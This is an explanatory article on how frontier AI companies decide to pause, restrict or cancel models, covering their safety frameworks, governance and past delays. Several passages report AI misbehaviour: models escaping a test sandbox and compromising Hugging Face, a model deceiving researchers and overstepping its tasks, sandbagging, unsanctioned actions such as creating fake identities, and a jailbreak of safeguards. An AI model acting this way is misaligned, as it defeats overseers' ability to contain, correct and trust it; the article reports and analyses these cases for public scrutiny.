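# Safety delays and safety resignations at frontier AI companies

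## What is delayed, and who decides

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, develop the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a safety delay, one of these companies postpones, restricts or cancels a model and gives safety or security as the reason. In a public resignation, a researcher leaves one of them and publicly gives safety concerns as a reason. Both happen occasionally, and outsiders study them because they have very little direct evidence of how seriously a company takes the dangers of what it builds.

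In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. By then the companies had settled on "pacing" as their common word for slowing down without stopping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it as the more anodyne term.

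### From pretraining to launch

A model starts with pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns from a large amount of text and other data. This produces the weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so theft is a worry from this stage on. A company can stop before pretraining begins, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announcing that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

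Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next, in which the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so a model can do damage before anyone has decided whether to sell it. According to Axios, OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

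A developer can pause all of its RL for days or weeks, but it can also pause a single activity within an hour of an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have broken through a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't need a committee to meet first, and outsiders would not normally hear about the pause.

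A company's own staff usually work with a new model before customers do. For GPT-6 Astra, which launched in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what people want, including staying within its permissions and reporting truthfully. "Blocking" presumably means that staff do not get to use a model that fails.

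Developers test a model throughout its development, and more heavily as launch approaches. Testers measure how dangerous the model's abilities are, then try to get around its safeguards. The company's published safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, which safeguards each level of ability requires, and therefore what should follow from the results. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. It can still limit the release by opening access in stages or restricting certain abilities to certain users.

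### Five kinds of stop

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out separate protections against malicious users, models that cause harm on their own, and theft and other security breaches. The kinds of delay differ considerably in which of these dangers they affect.

A **training pause** is a halt to some or all training of a model before any decision about its release, such as OpenAI's two weeks without RL on its newest models. A pause addresses what a model might do during training, which restrictions on customers cannot. It also bears most directly on theft, since nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Anthropic gave the security of its weights, together with alignment, as the reason for its six-week pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some work can continue,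 and OpenAI kept up smaller training runs and evaluations during its pause. The more lasting burden may be the safeguards that came with it. OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run.

In a **restricted release**, the company gives the model only to selected users and delays public access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company gives up sales to everyone else, but it can still charge the selected customers and learn from them. This mainly protects against misuse, because the company can pick users it trusts. It does much less about a model that oversteps its instructions, because choosing users carefully does not make the model more trustworthy. It also does not make the weights harder to steal.

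A **staged release** also begins small, but the developer plans to reach the public in steps, usually publishing weaker versions first and watching for harm in between. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019. GPT-6 Astra is a more recent but less clear-cut example. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying subscribers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to the restricted release of Mythos, and the two kinds of release do overlap. Staging adds little delay when the steps are days apart, but it also gives little protection, because the benefit comes from what the developer can learn and repair before the next step.

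A **cancelled release** is a decision not to launch a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company loses the expected sales and part of what it spent on the model, though it can use what it learned in the next one. Cancelling the release protects customers and the people they deal with from that model, but the company still holds the weights and may still use the model internally.

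The last kind of delay, a **postponed product feature**, leaves the underlying model on sale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). One problem was that the age-detection software had a 12% error rate, which could have let minors in, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. This kind of delay costs the company the revenue from one feature and protects its own users. The danger is real but much smaller in scale than those in the Preparedness Framework, where "severe harm" means at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic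 losses.

### Who decides, and who can overrule whom

At OpenAI, capability test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under an appendix to the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board of directors, which ranks above the chief executive, can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports.

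So the committee that examines the test results most closely can only advise. The on-call teams who may pause a training run after 30 minutes have more direct power, though over a much narrower area. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, keeps this arrangement and refers to the same appendix for the details. It adds that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI's own people judge what level is acceptable.

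At Anthropic, by contrast, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger the model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. In April 2026 it also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). Anthropic remains free to pause development in any circumstances it deems appropriate, according to the same history. Because this does not oblige Anthropic to pause,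 a pause depends heavily on what its leaders want.

Outside testers can investigate models and publish what they find. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking abilities, including attempts to create fake online identities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) goes further, proposing that outside evaluators get lasting access much like an employee's so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators by November. The tasks he lists for them do not include a veto over training or launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask for outside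 expert opinion.

The role of governments is less clear. The Californian and European laws behind the Frontier Governance Framework require OpenAI to document how it assesses and limits the most serious risks, but under that framework the company still decides whether to launch. A government can also exert pressure as a customer. Semafor noted that the Pentagon has banned Claude Mythos.

People with no formal role in the decision can also influence it. Staff, advisers and investors all opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, which the chief executive had announced himself, and the company dropped it.

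### Why outsiders read so much into delays and departures

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the Science Media Centre collected several academics' views in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford thought it "great news" that a company would stop a release, but wanted "a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

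Companies publish most about the models they launch, because they usually release a system card at launch. They may publish much less about a model that never launches, so the decision outsiders would most like to check can be the least documented. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of test results and recommendations. The public has no such right, and OpenAI may redact or condense what it publishes.

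Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Williams and Freund make the same complaint about the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and only narrow conditions trigger an independent review. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, but it did so only after the Hugging Face incident. Until then, an outsider could have read the accurate statement that OpenAI monitored its models and not known that some of these runs were unmonitored.

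Delays and resignations are more informative than statements of good intentions, which any company can issue without giving anything up. They have dates, and other people can often confirm them. A company that delays gives up time and perhaps revenue, and a researcher who resigns gives up a job. The people who made the choice had also seen material that the public has not. None of this proves that safety was the motive.

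Outsiders ultimately hope to infer a company's safety culture, meaning how far its people and incentives put safety first when doing so takes more time or money. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where it spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Nearly every developer will choose the safer course when it is also quicker and cheaper, so a company's safety culture is visible only when safety conflicts with speed or savings. Those conflicts mostly take place in meetings and private messages.

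Written rules do not show who decides in practice. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, but the published framework would read the same whether this happened every month or never. Even a complete list of overrulings could be empty because the committee had learned to recommend only what leadership would accept. The most important evidence may be of things that did not happen, such as a warning that an engineer decided not to send.

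Companies do describe their own culture. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but while outsiders can check the sacrifices Anthropic has made public, they can't count the times it faced the same choice and put speed first. Anthropic has also disclosed some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. These admissions are some evidence of candour, but Anthropic chose which lapses to disclose.

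## How test results turn into a delay

On paper, a safety delay starts with staff testing a model for a dangerous ability. They compare the result with a capability threshold (the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards) and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. An advisory group then makes a recommendation, executives decide, and the board can review the decision. The model may be delayed at several of these points because someone wants more tests or the safeguards are not ready.

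The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes this sequence, and the company was still applying it when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had begun a rewrite by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The other two frameworks are newer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April.

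### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI tracks three groups of dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before launch. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then looks at the results as a whole. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to bring out the ability.

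Tests can miss abilities because testers see only what they manage to get the model to do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best tools available and treats the result as a lower bound. Very high scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. While working on these, the model found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

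A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra could sandbag undetected, but most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI had told it to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag. The framework lets testers either use a method that overcomes sandbagging or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried.

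It is also unclear who at OpenAI now combines all the results. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company broke up its team for catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026 and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and says that its research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers.

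### From High to Critical

OpenAI has two thresholds for each group of abilities, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for exploitable flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

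OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it launches a High model. It must also protect the weights during development and, if the High rating is for hacking, guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. Even a Critical model that OpenAI never intends to release needs safeguards during development, because a model that can break into well-defended systems might break into OpenAI's. Until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, its policy is to "halt further development".

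This rule is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to an automatic pause. But when OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this point, but had not done so. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether the controls it announced that day meet a Critical standard, which the framework does not define.

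Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking is vaguer. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" for early warning. Once a model reaches the main threshold, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse for external release, but not for internal use or further development. A worrying result could therefore delay a launch, but probably not a training run unless security for the weights was inadequate.

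Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in sensitive positions, and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. The lack of a published threshold is therefore not enough to show that a delay is a pretext.

### Judging the safeguards

When a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend a launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. The group must aim to make its suggestions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it would probably prefer a narrower release to a long delay.

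The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and people can easily disagree about what is sufficient. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and said it doesn't make clear how much assurance is enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much depends on this judgement. Before its launch in April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing had confirmed this. The institute could not check the final version properly, but OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. The repaired safeguards may well have been good, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account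 of them.

OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice. For major launches, the company promises to publish its reasoning but not the group's recommendation, so the public may never learn that leaders rejected it. The board can reverse a decision, but neither the board nor its Safety and Security Committee has to approve a launch beforehand.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic shares an unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which should make it harder to leave out something embarrassing. It publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model, but a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks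 whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph, and the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

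### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general commitment to pause. It would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Before Anthropic changed its policy, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

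Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before the problem occurred.

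This argument has some merit, since a pause that leaves the total danger unchanged sets the company back a great deal for very little benefit. But competition is also the main reason pausing sets a company back, and a promise to pause is of little use unless it holds when pausing would do that. If the promise lapses whenever rivals continue, it mostly covers cases in which the company would have had little reason to break it.

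Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's models would meet this definition only if they could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reached twice its previous pace, plausibly because of automated research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
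- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if one close rival is careless, or just secretive about its safeguards, although this is the case that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, and in November 2026 it delayed a pretraining run even though no clause required it to.

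Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding the company to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments.

The old promise was probably weaker than those employees thought, because Anthropic could always change the safety procedures it had to keep up with. In October 2024 it replaced its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own with a "checkpoint" that led only to more tests and preparation. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The reasons Anthropic gave for these changes may have been good, but a company that can move a threshold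 as a model approaches it has another way to avoid a pause.

### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

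Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, but the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a major role. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

If another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind can count that in its ordinary assessment as a reason to think that releasing its own model adds little risk. It has no special procedure for doing so and does not commit to telling anyone if this affected the decision.

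OpenAI's conditions are the strictest, mainly because outsiders would hear about the change. But all three companies would have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, and they would have an interest in finding them poor. Standards could also fall gradually, as each company treats the others' latest release as the new baseline. OpenAI's rule that it must stay ahead of the weaker company slows this down but does not prevent it.

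### Results that no threshold settles

A company sometimes announces that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above. The company can be fairly confident that a model that does badly on such a test lacks the ability, but a model that does well may or may not have it. OpenAI reports that it has cautiously treated models in this second group as if they had crossed the threshold. A delay on these grounds is stronger evidence that the tests have become too easy than that the model is dangerous.

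Alignment failures fit the thresholds even less well. OpenAI's thresholds measure what a model can do, so a model does not cross one by lying to researchers or exceeding its permissions. The Preparedness Framework does list sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its "Research Categories", but these have no High or Critical level. Deception can still count against a model that is dangerous for other reasons. OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe by showing "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. But the framework gives no figure for how much deception is too much, so OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over such behaviour must have rested largely on judgement.

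Google DeepMind has a threshold that comes closer to the problem. A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its own situation and getting round basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control. The company then periodically assesses the danger, including from its own use of the model, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. This threshold is also based on ability, though the assessments can take the model's actual behaviour into account.

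In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. This documentation is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI treats a full one as an aspiration. If OpenAI adopted the requirement, missing evidence could delay a training run as well as a launch.

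### Rushed tests and missing system cards

A careful testing procedure does not help much if staff don't have time to follow it. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to employees, the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff.

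OpenAI describes the testing differently in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It says more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, but months of work on early versions do not make up for a hurried check of the nearly finished one, because the last stages of training can change a model's abilities and its safeguards.

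In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for tests that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. The new version of its Preparedness Framework, published a few days later, relies on the same idea, that faster releases call for tests that can keep up. Automated tests do save time, so short testing is not necessarily careless, but these tests are worse at finding dangers that nobody thought to test for.

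That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", so how it describes a model largely determines whether outsiders see any results.

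In 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's protections, and it published a system card at launch. But only a few months earlier, a respected outside tester did not get to test the final version of GPT-5.5. The frameworks set no minimum testing time that would have prevented this.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they launch a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January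 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 53 makes it harder to launch a major model without publishing anything about its dangers. It might not have covered GPT-4.1, because coverage depends on how much computing power was used to train the model. Neither law sets a capability threshold, a minimum testing time or a rule about when to pause. Developers set these themselves, and in California they can change them if they publish the new version with their reasons.

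Companies can also choose which of their documents the law applies to. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets California's requirements. This document defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework uses. Its highest tier for hacking has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. But the instruction to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI keeps as a statement of its own approach. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. Under SB 53, California probably cannot enforce Anthropic's commitments to delay unless the company has repeated them in those documents.

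## Earlier delays and how they turned out

Most of the earlier delays happened before any of these laws or frameworks existed. Companies had no thresholds to cite, so they gave their own reasons for each delay, sometimes only afterwards.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), and released only a version with 124 million. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision.

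Larger versions followed, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes these nine months as a staged release that OpenAI chose instead of a full launch in February. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It switched to a staged release in May, as MIT Technology Review noted that summer. The paper makes the decision look more planned than it probably was.

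OpenAI used the delay to have four research institutions study GPT-2. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist positions and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model's text, but considered that too low to rely on the detector alone.

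None of this was very reassuring, but OpenAI released the full model, partly because people found its output only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. That is a fair argument for one step, but it would also justify almost any release if the steps were small enough.

By the end, the delay in releasing GPT-2 probably offered little protection. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A student group then published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

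OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by talking to security experts and watching public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual misuse. Most of these people seemed to lack the skill to do much harm, and OpenAI thought that media attention to its announcement had prompted the discussion. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The review can't show whether the delay prevented misuse or whether there was little to prevent.

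Similar misuse appeared with later models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. OpenAI had been roughly right about the kind of misuse to expect, but had expected it several years too early.

Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI wanted publicity. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special, and some saw no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The Next Web quoted a complaint that journalists had received early access while its writer knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. VentureBeat pointed out that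 other researchers could not fully verify the results without it. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI may well have wanted both publicity and time to study the model. The critics had a point about the announcement, but publicity alone does not explain nine months of research with outside partners. Some of that research made the model look more dangerous, and some made it look less so.

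A staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased version private. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of launching it. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it worried rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. It was mainly concerned about how competitors would respond to Claude.

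The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google announced rival chatbots within about ten weeks. Anthropic began deploying Claude roughly a year after training it, once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back may have postponed the race by some months, but one company could not prevent it. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026, when it gave up its general commitment to pause.

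Anthropic's 2022 delay was probably the most expensive of the early delays, because the company gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot. That makes its stated motive more believable. But Anthropic wrote only two sentences about the decision, after the fact, and did not explain who made it or what evidence they had. The company was also about a year old at the time and may not have been ready to run a product for millions of people.

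Some people who spoke with Anthropic's leaders that year came away believing that the company would only release second-best models. *Core views on AI safety* contains no such promise. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its rivals on most common benchmarks. Outsiders who had interpreted one decision to wait as a lasting rule accused the company of quietly changing its policy.

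OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. It said it spent six of those seven months on safety research and improvement. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The testers found that it could not, but they did not have the final version. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content.

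It isn't clear how much of this was a delay, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date. Companies also need time after pretraining to turn a model into a product, and some of that work makes the model both safer and more useful.

In February 2023, during the testing period and five weeks before the launch, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. The chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT during these months, and Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said that the board had learned of that launch on Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. Her account suggests that the board had little control over the timing of launches, though it is not evidence about how well OpenAI tested GPT-4.

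According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and promoting the model more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI launched in March anyway, and competition did intensify, though ChatGPT had already started much of it. Users also found ways around GPT-4's safeguards within days. The worst harms people feared, such as help with biological weapons, are not known to have occurred with this model.

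OpenAI did not treat these six months as a minimum for later models, as its hurried tests of GPT-4o showed.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight model since GPT-2, one whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI postponed it twice, but only the second postponement was a safety delay. According to ActuIA, Altman attributed the first, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again, saying in a statement quoted by BGR that OpenAI needed "to run additional safety tests". He gave no new date.

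The safety argument for delaying this open-weight model is stronger than for most models. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as writing that "this one can't be deprecated."

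The indefinite delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). In a paper published with it, OpenAI's researchers described retraining the larger version, as a malicious user might, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the company's High threshold. Outsiders can repeat such a test because they have the weights, although few have OpenAI's resources for training. It is less clear which tests OpenAI added after 11 July, and therefore what the delay achieved.

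OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, saw the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a strong new open model that same week. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model, but the competition also gave it a reason to hurry.

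Within a month of the release, the security company ESET found ransomware that used the smaller version to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Real misuse would be hard to count, because OpenAI can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

When Altman announced ChatGPT's adult mode in October 2025, he promised it for December. That December, another OpenAI executive moved it to the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. In March, OpenAI dropped that date too, to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely, this time to research the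 effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

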